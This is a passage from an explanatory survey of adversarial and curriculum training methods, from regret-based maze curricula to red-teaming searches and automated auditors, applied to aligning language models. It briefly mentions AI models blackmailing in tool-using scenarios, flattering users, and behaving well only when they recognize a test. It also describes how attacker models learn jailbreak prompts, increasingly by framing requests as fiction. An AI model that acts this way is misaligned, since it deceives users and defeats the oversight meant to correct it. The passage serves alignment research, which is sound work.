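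The regret-based methods mostly performed as the theory predicts. They picked distinguishing levels far more often than chance, and in Cheese in the Corner all of them learned the true goal at a share of 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, including 1 in 100,000. Level replay with the practical estimate was the weakest combination overall. Maps of the results by cheese position showed that some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular cells.

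Regret-based runs took roughly twice as long to compute, because the agent also had to play levels that it didn't learn from. But extra training alone did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with domain randomization eventually learned the true goal at a share of 1 in 1,000. At lower shares, they were less robust after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

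Training with an adversary that minimized return failed here, as it had in earlier work. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable with most training mixes, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

### When the estimate hides the failure

The most important exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate can detect a failure only if the agent has at some point done better on the same level. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so a mouse that hoards keys seldom gets a high return by luck.

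Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.8, the mouse usually gets 1.0, and its best run scored 1.1. The true regret is 1.8, but the estimate is 0.1. An ordinary level on which the mouse's results vary more will get a higher estimate. The adversary therefore failed to favor the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL's editing made this worse by filling the store with variations on the wrong levels.

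The chatbot that praises every hopeless business plan poses the same difficulty. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* likewise finds that current regret estimates miss challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. The paper's replacement estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, identified harder levels and outperformed the existing ones. ACCEL's success with exact regret is best read as evidence of what regret could achieve if developers could measure it.

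### Why the wrong goal comes first

Experiments with the dish help explain why training settles on a proxy. To make the dish easier to learn, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded its position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but changed little for the regret-based methods.

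In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of this preference for what is easy to learn. They trained a mouse in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of the episodes. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped in the middle phase, it would have produced a corner-seeking mouse, even though most of the training levels were distinguishing.

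In their theory, an idealized learner weighs regret against complexity. It switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one after n* episodes, where

n* / log n* = (extra complexity) / (regret saved)

When few levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, switching to the right goal reduces average regret only slightly, so the model keeps the wrong goal for longer. Cutting the share of these levels to a tenth would delay the switch more than tenfold. A curriculum that increases their share should make the switch happen sooner, but this is a prediction, because Elliott and colleagues trained on fixed mixes of levels. How closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner is also unknown.

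Wrong goals can also outlast the training stage that produced them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of a particular color and shape, 96 of them on one object and then another. When offered pairs of objects after the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first training object, even if the second training object had none of those features. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents learned a much weaker preference for the new feature, because an agent that already seeks red objects can collect red crosses without learning much about crosses.

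In these 108 runs, the second stage contained only the new object, so training never penalized an agent for keeping its tendency to seek the old one. This later training was non-distinguishing, in the sense used in the mouse example. Value training usually comes after a model has learned a great deal, so adding good examples may leave an earlier tendency in place unless some scenarios penalize that tendency.

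### Whether the adversary can produce the revealing situation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how much the adversary's range of levels matters by removing all distinguishing levels from the training mix. When ACCEL's edits could not move the cheese, ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to copy, and the agents misgeneralized. When the edits could move the cheese to a random cell, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization, even with the practical estimate of regret.

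The second result is encouraging, but it depended on the developers' choice to let edits move the cheese. They didn't need to suspect in advance that the mouse would learn to go to the corner, but without that choice no edit could have revealed it.

The training situations that reveal a wrong goal may not have to match deployment exactly. In another experiment, the levels that distinguished the goals placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner. Agents trained with domain randomization still failed when the cheese could be anywhere. Regret-based methods made the distinguishing levels more common in training, and in some cases the agents learned to find the cheese across the whole maze.

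Whatever the scenario writer can vary is a language model's equivalent of movable cheese. An adversary limited to plain chats could not have produced the tool-using scenarios in which Claude resorted to blackmail. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes widening such training to cover more types of decision and more contexts in which a model faces them, but notes that little work has directly tested this for alignment.

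Training may be unable to reach some situations, however broad it is. Suppose a model has learned to behave well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes every training scenario as a test, all of them are non-distinguishing, and no adversary can find the high-regret case.

Two situations can also look identical to the model but call for different answers, as when a nurse and a person in danger send the same question about a drug overdose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens by up to the regret that no policy can avoid. If the worst such pair forces a regret of 0.3, a policy can also have a regret of 0.3 on unrelated levels and still count as a minimax regret policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how training stalls at this point because the adversary keeps choosing levels on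 which the agent cannot improve, and proposes a refinement.

### Whether the reward is right when the goals diverge

In the mazes, the program can always detect whether the mouse has reached the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is equally reliable in every distinguishing level, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these corner cases.

This assumption is the more serious one for value training, because a regret-maximizing adversary pushes the model toward whatever the reward favors. Suppose the judge scores agreeable answers above honest ones whenever honesty would upset the user. An honest model then has high measured regret in those scenarios, while a flattering model has none. The adversary would find the conversations where honest and flattering answers differ, and training on them would make the model less honest.

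Even a judge that never makes a mistake in training may not be enough to stop a model learning the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements but not about sunshine, which nobody recorded, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

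One system might report what it believes, while another reports whatever the evaluators would accept as true. As long as the evaluators are right, both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Their definition of a training strategy includes the choice of which situations to train on, so the result also applies to adversarial curricula. Like the first theorem about the mouse, it shows that the wrong outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

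The two systems differ only in situations where the evaluators would be wrong. If training leaves those situations out, no level distinguishes the systems. Adding them makes the reward favor the system that gives the answers evaluators would accept. Developers can make such situations rarer by letting the judge see more than the model does. For instance, the writer of an invented scenario can decide a hidden fact and reveal it only to the judge. But Friedl and colleagues expect that some facts of interest will always remain hidden from the people asking.

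## Training where the model succeeds only sometimes

In the mouse experiments, ACCEL was reliable with exact regret but not with estimated regret. Rutherford and colleagues examined which levels the usual estimates select and concluded that these estimates miss levels at the edge of an agent's ability, which the agent solves on some attempts but not others. They proposed training directly on those levels.

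### What the practical scores select

The main test case was JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot drives across a cluttered area 11 meters square. The robot has no map. It gets laser distance readings, its own speed and the direction of the goal, and it has to reach the goal without hitting anything.

Rutherford and colleagues took the best agent trained using prioritized level replay with the Maximum Monte Carlo score. They ran it on random levels and collected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then reran the agent on these levels and compared each level's regret scores with its success rate, p, and its learnability, p(1 − p).

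Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability, and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as levels the robot solved half the time. These scores are meant to track regret, not learnability, but a correlation with the success rate is a problem for tracking regret too. If every success earns about the same reward, regret on a solvable level is proportional to the failure rate, 1 − p, so a score that rises with the success rate tends to favor levels with lower regret.

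This test used a single trained agent, but the levels that the curricula stored during training are consistent with its result. On average, agents already succeeded in about 85% of attempts on levels stored by the replay method, and in 94% to 97% on levels stored by ACCEL. Average learnability was at most 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. The agents therefore did much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

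Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the agent's value predictions, which both scores depend on. A robot that senses only nearby obstacles can't predict well whether the route ahead is clear.

They did not conclude that regret is the wrong target. In one experiment they generated only solvable levels and scored each by 1 − p, where p is the success rate. This score is close to exact regret in this task, and it did as well as the method they proposed. It did badly when the generator could also produce impossible levels, because these have a success rate of zero and so get the highest score. Exact regret worked, but only because a program could check which levels were solvable.

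### Sampling for Learnability

The argument for p(1 − p) starts from a task in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. On each attempt, the agent has a probability p of succeeding and so of having a success to learn from. The most its success rate can still rise is 1 − p. Multiplying the chance of improvement by the room for improvement gives a rough expected improvement:

p × (1 − p)

A level that the agent solves one time in ten scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A level it solves nine times in ten gets the same score, because successes are common but the agent has little room to improve. The formula is also the variance of a pass/fail result, which measures how inconsistent the agent is.

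The resulting algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, is simpler than the regret-based curricula. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the current agent play each for 2,000 steps, without learning from them.
2. Calculate the success rate p on each level, and from it p(1 − p).
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
4. Train the agent for 50 updates, each on 256 levels, half of them from this selection and half newly generated. Then start again at step 1.

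For the robot task, they trained only on the top 100 levels. The method needs no value predictions and no second agent. The levels it selected had an average success rate of 59%. Their average learnability was 0.22, compared with 0.01 for all the random levels it sampled.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested other scoring formulas. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate between 0 and 1 beat the existing curricula in the robot task, but by less than p(1 − p) did. The benefit therefore came partly from excluding levels that the agent always or never solved, and partly from favoring levels with success rates near 0.5. Moving the score's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly, but moving it to 0.99 hurt performance badly.

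### Testing agents on their worst levels

Researchers usually test these agents on a few mazes designed by hand. Rutherford and colleagues objected that such mazes are arbitrary and don't test the central promise of regret-based training, good performance in the worst solvable case.

They instead generate 10,000 random, solvable levels and let the trained agent play each one ten times. They pick out the levels where that agent did worst, say the bottom 1%, and have it play them again. Only the second round counts, because some levels end up in the bottom 1% through bad luck, and counting the first round would make the agent look worse than it is. The average success rate in the second round is the agent's conditional value at risk. This measure is stricter than an overall average, but it still can't reveal failures on layouts that the generator hardly ever produces.

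With one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels. On the worst levels, Sampling for Learnability did better than domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, and only exact regret matched it. With four robots on the same map, the existing curricula did no better than domain randomization, while Sampling for Learnability did better than all of them on both hand-designed maps and 100 random ones.

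The choice of test mattered on the standard maze task, where most methods scored about the same on the hand-designed mazes but Sampling for Learnability did clearly better on the worst random ones. The fourth task was XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from one task to the next. Sampling for Learnability beat domain randomization there, and it beat prioritized level replay with the same computing time.

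Sampling for Learnability differs from the older methods in more than its score, so Rutherford and colleagues also tested p(1 − p) as the score in prioritized level replay and ACCEL. Both methods did better with it than with Maximum Monte Carlo, which supports their diagnosis that the older methods' main weakness was their scores.

### A better estimate of regret

If the estimates are at fault, another option is to try to improve them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead and colleagues, does this with Maximised Negative Advantage. They observed that on a challenging level an agent usually does worse than it predicted, which keeps positive value loss low, and that it seldom has the very good run that Maximum Monte Carlo depends on.

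The new score instead looks for points in an attempt where the agent's prospects were much better than what followed. Leaving out the discount factor, the score at step t, looking n steps ahead, is

G = max over k ≤ n of [ R(k) + V(sₜ₊ₖ) ] − [ R(n) + V(sₜ₊ₙ) ]

Here R(k) is the reward collected in the k steps after t, and V is the agent's prediction of its remaining return. Suppose an agent in a maze with a locked door predicts a return of 0.3 at the start. It picks up the key, and its prediction rises to 0.8. Then it wanders off, and the prediction drops to 0.1. It has collected no reward yet, so G is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

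The best policy could also have reached the spot with the key, and from there it would do at least as well as the current agent. So if the predictions are accurate and nothing in the level is random, the highest return predicted for the agent at any point in the attempt is a lower bound on the best achievable return. The full score averages G over all steps of the attempt and over different values of n.

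However, predictions can be too optimistic, which might give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

They also proposed DEGen, a level generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it. A generator like PAIRED's finishes the whole maze before the agent moves and then receives one reward for all its decisions, so it is hard to learn which walls affected the reward. In DEGen, the agent sees a square of 5 by 5 cells, and the generator fills in only the cells that have just come into view. Each decision is rewarded with the regret scores from the agent's next few steps, so feedback is much more frequent, and walls that the agent never sees no longer add noise.

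Mead and colleagues tested these changes in ordinary mazes, in mazes with a key and a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes into storage places. In most random mazes with a key, the agent can ignore the key, so a good curriculum has to find the few where the locked door blocks the way. The figures are average success rates on hand-designed levels over eight training runs.

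| Method | Maze | Maze with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Level replay, Maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Level replay, new score | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, new score | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, new score | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the mazes, the better regret estimate beat learnability, especially when the agent needed the key. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability falls short there because it depends only on how an attempt ended. DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training mazes. When these were 21 by 21 cells, its agents solved 80% of the test mazes with a key, compared with 43% for level replay and 31% for ACCEL, all using the new score.

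Sokoban is an exception, since ACCEL did much better there with the old score than with the new one. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and the rest tend to be hard, so Mead and colleagues suspect that a score that favors difficult levels is less useful there. Each method also got the same number of updates, but not the same computing time. DEGen took about 26 hours per run and the two replay methods took about six to seven, so DEGen may not be worth the extra time in small mazes.

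### Choosing problems for language models by success rate

A language model already answers each question several times during GRPO training, so its success rate on that question, p, is easy to estimate. Foster and colleagues used this in LILO, a method inspired by Sampling for Learnability that treats each mathematics question as a level. At every training step, LILO draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model answer each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p).

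They also gave a more general argument for the formula. A small update improves the average reward roughly in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, and under some assumptions that length has a ceiling:

‖∇J‖² ≤ C × p(1 − p)

J is the average reward on the question, and C depends on how strongly changes to the model's parameters affect its answers. A large improvement therefore requires high learnability, but high learnability does not guarantee one. The argument is weaker still for GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores and so cancels the dependence on p(1 − p) for questions with mixed results.

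Foster and colleagues tested LILO with three reinforcement learning algorithms on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, final test accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher with LILO than with ordinary sampling. LILO also reached ordinary sampling's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps. LILO makes a new selection of questions at every step because keeping a store of learnable questions and refreshing it only occasionally, as Sampling for Learnability does, led to severe overfitting.

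*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on coding agents and mathematics, gives another reason to train on tasks where the model succeeds about half the time. With pass/fail rewards, a 50% success rate maximizes the number of pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Among eight attempts, four successes give 16 such pairs, while one success gives seven. When a task's success rate is far from 50%, the method starts new attempts partway through earlier ones to move the rate closer, rather than discarding the task. This made training up to twice as fast.

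Selecting problems can't help much once the pool has run out of useful ones. Faro and colleagues trained a model for 500 steps to calculate probabilities for dice rolls. With a fixed set of difficulty settings, uniform sampling reached 31.9% accuracy and prioritizing by their regret estimate reached 31.2%. Discarding problems whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, as DAPO does, reached 25.4% for the same total number of sampled answers. Accuracy with these methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps.

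The paper's own method also edits the settings, for example by changing the number of dice, and mostly edits those where the model succeeds between 5% and 95% of the time. It reached 71.8%, compared with 47.1% for edits without regret-based selection, so editing and selection work best together. The method resembles ACCEL, and its results suggest that a success rate is most useful for deciding which new problems to write.

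These tasks all have answers that a program can check. Conversations don't, but some developers use a judge to apply the same filter to open-ended tasks. *VeriGraph* (2026), on agents that analyze data, counts an answer as a pass if the judge's score exceeds a threshold, and keeps prompts with a pass rate between 10% and 80%. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three bands for tasks that a judge grades against a written list of criteria. Training on prompts with pass rates of 20% to 50% gave the best results on two general writing and chat tests. On the creative one, that band scored 39.5 points, compared with 37.1 for 40% to 60% and 35.1 for 10% to 30%. On a legal benchmark, the 40% to 60% band was best. The hardest band also contained less than half as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

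### Ordering safety examples by difficulty

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a related idea on safety training. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Each pair had a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

They did not measure difficulty by success rate. Instead, the untrained model answered each prompt once, and a small text-comparison model measured how similar this answer was in meaning to each answer in the pair:

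margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

An example with a high margin is easy because the model already answers much like the safe response. Kumar and colleagues sorted the examples from easy to hard and split them into three stages. Within each stage, they trained on the easiest examples first and gradually added harder ones. DPO penalizes the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference model, and after each stage they used the newly trained model as the reference for the next.

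They tried this on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards had been removed. On three sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data, the average rate of harmful responses was 23.5% after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after the full curriculum. The success rate of five jailbreak attacks, which try to trick a model into complying, fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The models still answered almost all harmless requests in a test for over-refusal.

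The order of the examples explains only part of the improvement. Training from easy to hard without the other changes lowered the average harmful response rate to about 19%. Adding harder examples gradually in a single stage lowered it to about 14%. The improvement was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of training prompts, the harmful response rate dropped from 24.2% to 3.8%.

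The curriculum postpones the hardest examples but never drops them. Each training pair includes a safe answer, so the model can learn from these examples even if its own answers are always unsafe, which it couldn't do with GRPO.

### What a success rate leaves out

Sampling for Learnability requires each attempt to either pass or fail, so a developer who uses a judge's scores has to choose a passing threshold. If a judge gives eight answers scores of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, a threshold of 6 gives a learnability of 0.23, while a threshold of 9 gives zero. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the scores instead, and the argument by Foster and colleagues covers this case, but neither group tested it.

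Mixed results also don't guarantee that there is something to learn. Foster and colleagues give the example of guessing a coin toss, which a model will get right half the time however long it trains. A judge that passes half of all answers at random would likewise produce the maximum learnability of 0.25. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) tries to avoid such cases by favoring tasks whose rewards respond more to further training. This generally made success rates during training rise faster, and the effect was clearer in mathematics than in logic.

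The extra attempts add little time in a simulator. In the maze task, Sampling for Learnability spent 2.2 seconds choosing levels for every 35 seconds of training, because it could run 25,000 levels in parallel. The attempts add more time with a language model. In Foster and colleagues' smaller runs, LILO sampled about four times as many answers, which lengthened each training step from 220 to 280 seconds. *CircuitLens* (2026) reports that sorting a pool of mathematics problems before training took 65,912 answers, with only four per problem. Long conversations with a simulated user would take even more compute.

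*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) saves some sampling by stopping once there are enough answers to classify a question. Measuring the success rate only once is not enough, because the model keeps changing. The method in *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) picks problems by their past success rates, then checks them again before using them. Most of the problems it rejected at the second check had become too easy. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes repeating the filter between the major stages of training a small reasoning model.

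For value training, the most serious gap is still consistent failure, as with the chatbot that praises every hopeless business plan. The improved regret score doesn't help, because it is also zero for anything the agent has never solved. Even if the chatbot were honest once in fifty tries, all eight answers in a sample would be flattering 85% of the time.

Developers may be able to reach such failures indirectly. On the hardest dice problems, Faro and colleagues' method reached 20.7% accuracy, while the standard methods stayed below 5.5%. The method repeatedly edited problems the model could sometimes solve, until the edits produced ones it could not solve before. For the flattering chatbot, a developer could start with a user who asks for harsh criticism and move gradually toward one who hopes for praise. This works only if the steps are small enough for the model to succeed sometimes at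 each one. Small steps are much harder to identify between conversations than between dice problems, where a developer can simply add one more die.

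## Searching widely for varied failures

A developer can train a chatbot out of flattery in small steps only after noticing that it flatters. Advocates of wide search worry more about weaknesses nobody has thought to look for. They also distrust any single score, such as regret or learnability, as a guide, because a search that maximizes one number tends to keep finding whichever weakness raises it most easily.

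Tava (2026) measured this narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. One language model learned by reinforcement learning to write prompts that would make another comply with harmful requests, and it was rewarded only for success. Across three runs, the share of 26 harmful behaviors that it could elicit on the first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Meanwhile, its prompts for any one behavior became more alike. Tava compared them using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together, and found that the average distance between prompts fell by 37% to 39%. The share of successful prompts that presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% by the end.

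The experiment had no comparison run with a reward for variety, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the reward. Whatever the cause, a model trained against such prompts gets a lot of practice with one kind of disguise and little with the others.

### Breeding problems and solutions together

Research on open-ended learning aims to build systems that keep inventing new problems and solving them. Its main argument against training directly on a hard problem is that solving it often depends on first solving others that look unrelated, and nobody can predict which ones will help. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) built a system around such "stepping stones" for the two-legged walker that ACCEL later used.

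POET starts with one flat course and an untrained agent, and grows this into a population of up to 20 courses, each with its own agent that keeps training on it. From time to time, POET makes random changes to courses whose agents already do well, such as widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps a new course only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones. It also regularly tests each agent on the other courses, and replaces a course's agent whenever another does better. About half of these attempts led to a replacement.

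In one case, an agent on a flat course had settled into moving forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it learned to stand up and jump. POET later copied the upright agent back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

Wang and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch on each of three hard courses that POET had invented and solved. The best of these agents scored 40, and solving a course required 230. The agents had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, because a fall lost them 100 points. A simpler curriculum, which started on flat ground and made the course steadily harder, moving directly toward the target, often reached the easier of POET's courses but not the harder ones.

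That comparison favors POET, because the targets were courses it had already solved. The straight-line curriculum also got only as much training as POET had spent on the course and its ancestors, excluding the other branches. In a fairer test, with transfers between courses switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult class. Still, POET can't be directed toward a particular target, and each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, with far more simulation than ACCEL later needed for terrain of comparable difficulty.

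### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

A search can also exploit a novelty score. For example, a scenario generator could score well by changing the user's name, city and type of business without testing anything new. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) warn in *OMNI* that formulas for novelty often reward many superficially different but trivial solutions. Curricula based on learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, have a similar problem because an agent can keep improving at minor variations of something it already does well.

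OMNI's solution is to use a language model as the judge, on the grounds that it has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people find interesting or boring. Given the tasks the agent can already do, the model picks out others that would be worth learning. OMNI then samples tasks according to learning progress, but cuts the sampling weight of the boring ones to a thousandth.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. Agents that drew tasks at random learned 3 of the useful tasks, those that followed learning progress learned 9, and those trained with OMNI learned 14. Across the useful and repetitive tasks combined, OMNI's agents learned 82 and the learning-progress agents learned 55, even though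 OMNI seldom chose the repetitive ones.

The researchers had added the repetition themselves, however, and it is easy to see that collecting seven pieces of wood adds little to collecting six. OMNI also did well when the distractors combined useful tasks or reworded them. Deciding whether two conversations test the same weakness in a chatbot is probably harder.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list of tasks with tasks that a language model generates. The model receives several similar tasks from an archive, including some that agents failed, and describes a new one. It then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a test for success. A check compares the new task with its nearest neighbors in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise an agent trains on it, starting from a policy that solved a similar task. If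 the agent fails, the language model revises the task, and after several failed revisions the archive records it as unsolved.

In one run, agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks no longer involved pushing anything. This keeps the tasks learnable, but a developer looking for weaknesses would want the search to return to pushing boxes.

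Removing either the archive or the judgments of how interesting tasks were made the tasks less varied. The automatic tests for success matched human participants' verdicts only 72.7% of the time. Each task had its own specialist agent, so the experiment doesn't show that varied tasks make a single agent more capable.

### Writing levels for a single agent

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (February 2026), Mitsides, Faldor and Cully train a single agent to play Craftax, a game in which most skills depend on earlier ones. An open-weight language model, Qwen3-235B, writes new levels as code. It can change the terrain, the monsters, the agent's starting equipment, and rules such as how much damage a blow does.

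Each new level is a variation on a parent from the archive. A level qualifies as a parent only if the agent solves it at least half the time and fails more than three-quarters of its attempts on any existing variations. The system favors qualifying levels with high learnability. It gives the language model a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and the model writes a variation. The agent does 20% of its training on the real game and the rest on new and stored levels.

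One early level provided workstations and good equipment while the agent learned to make iron armor. Once the agent could do this, the language model wrote a version of the level without them. The agent's average success rate on its training levels stayed near 50% throughout.

After two billion steps, the agent's average score on unfamiliar worlds was 48.6, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative, which was ordinary training with no curriculum. It made iron armor in 47% of episodes, compared with 15%, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no agent trained by another method did. The rival curricula, including Sampling for Learnability, could only choose between random terrain layouts, so they could not give the agent equipment or weaken a monster. Much of the advantage therefore came from a wider range of possible levels, as with PAIRED's extra blocks.

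Mitsides and colleagues also removed or weakened parts of the system:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.6 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.9 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the level | 42.8 |
| Language model knows nothing about the agent's performance or the parent level | 41.1 |

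Letting a language model design levels freely without feedback was thus no better than having no curriculum. Choosing parents at random lowered performance by only two points on average, but the success rate against gnome warriors fell from 15% to 0.6%. In these results, the wide range of levels helped only when the agent's successes and failures guided the search.

### Rainbow Teaming: a grid of failures

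The version of this idea for language models borrows from quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each of many kinds. Let f(x) measure how effective a prompt x is at causing a failure, and let d(x) be the kind of prompt it is. For every kind z, the search looks for

the x that maximizes f(x), subject to d(x) = z

An algorithm called MAP-Elites does this with an archive in the form of a grid. Each cell holds the best solution so far of one kind, so a very effective prompt can't push out prompts of other kinds. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to prompts that make a model give unsafe answers. Their grid had ten categories of risk, such as fraud, and ten styles, such as role play, which gave 100 cells. Each round has four steps:

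1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a different cell to fill, preferably one whose current prompt is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Give the new prompt to the target model.
4. Have a judge compare the answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. Keep whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer.

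The judge compares pairs of answers because a search can reach the maximum of a fixed scale, after which the score can't reflect further improvement. Language models' judgments also match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two less guarded models. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between versions of the search have more lasting value. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cell. As in POET, a solution to one problem was often a good starting point for another.

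A search that looks only for failures can end up selecting impossible questions, just as an adversary that minimizes return can end up selecting impossible tasks. This matters little for harmful requests, since the model can always refuse. For factual questions, Samvelyan and colleagues compared the target's answers with those of a larger model. Like PAIRED's antagonist, the larger model provides evidence that a better answer was possible.

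The researchers also used the prompts as training data. A larger Llama model wrote safe refusals to 1,200 of them, and Llama 2-chat 7B learned to imitate these refusals. The success rate of 300 other prompts from the same search then fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the resulting archive worked. The 300 prompts had come from a search aimed at the old model, so testing on them greatly underestimated the remaining weakness.

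Later work has tried to make the grid less restrictive. *RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that storing only one prompt per cell limits variety and that comparing prompts in pairs is inefficient. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains a set of attacking models to behave differently from one another. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that reliably make a model act out of character. A category is more useful than a single prompt for value training, because a developer can write many new scenarios from it.

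### Auditors that hold whole conversations

Rainbow Teaming tests one prompt and one answer at a time, but some failures appear only after several turns or when a model can use tools. Automated auditors cover these cases. Anthropic launched one, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Petri takes a set of seed instructions, which are short, plain-language descriptions of situations to explore. For each seed, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools that the target model calls. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the finished transcript on behaviors including deception, flattery, power-seeking and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says that testing a new hypothesis this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

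The tool's release post, *Petri*, argues that models can misbehave in so many ways that a developer who can test only a handful of behaviors will probably miss much of what matters. The Decoder reported that Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios in the pilot study. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 seeds.

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, generates a configurable set of tests for a behavioral trait that the researcher specifies, instead of starting from a list of situations. The tests need no labeled correct answers, so Bloom can cover any trait that someone thinks to specify. Researchers can use it to look more closely at a trait they already suspect, whereas Petri is better suited to a broad check of a new model.

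Both tools can catch the consistent failures that learnability misses, because the judge can detect flattery without a mix of good and bad answers. Rare failures are still hard to find. If a model failed once in 1,000 tries on average, a single pass through 170 scenarios would miss the failure 84% of the time.

Like the adversaries in the mazes, an auditor is limited to the situations it can produce, which here are those the researchers or the auditor model would think of. The results also depend on how realistic the simulated users and tools are.

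### Putting the variety into training

The kind of generator that auditors use to measure behavior could also supply training scenarios. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for this with an analogy from image recognition. A network that has learned to recognize forks with three to five tines may well fail on a fork with two or six, and more photographs of four-tined forks won't help much. The training set needs forks with unusual numbers of tines, as well as variation in things that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting.

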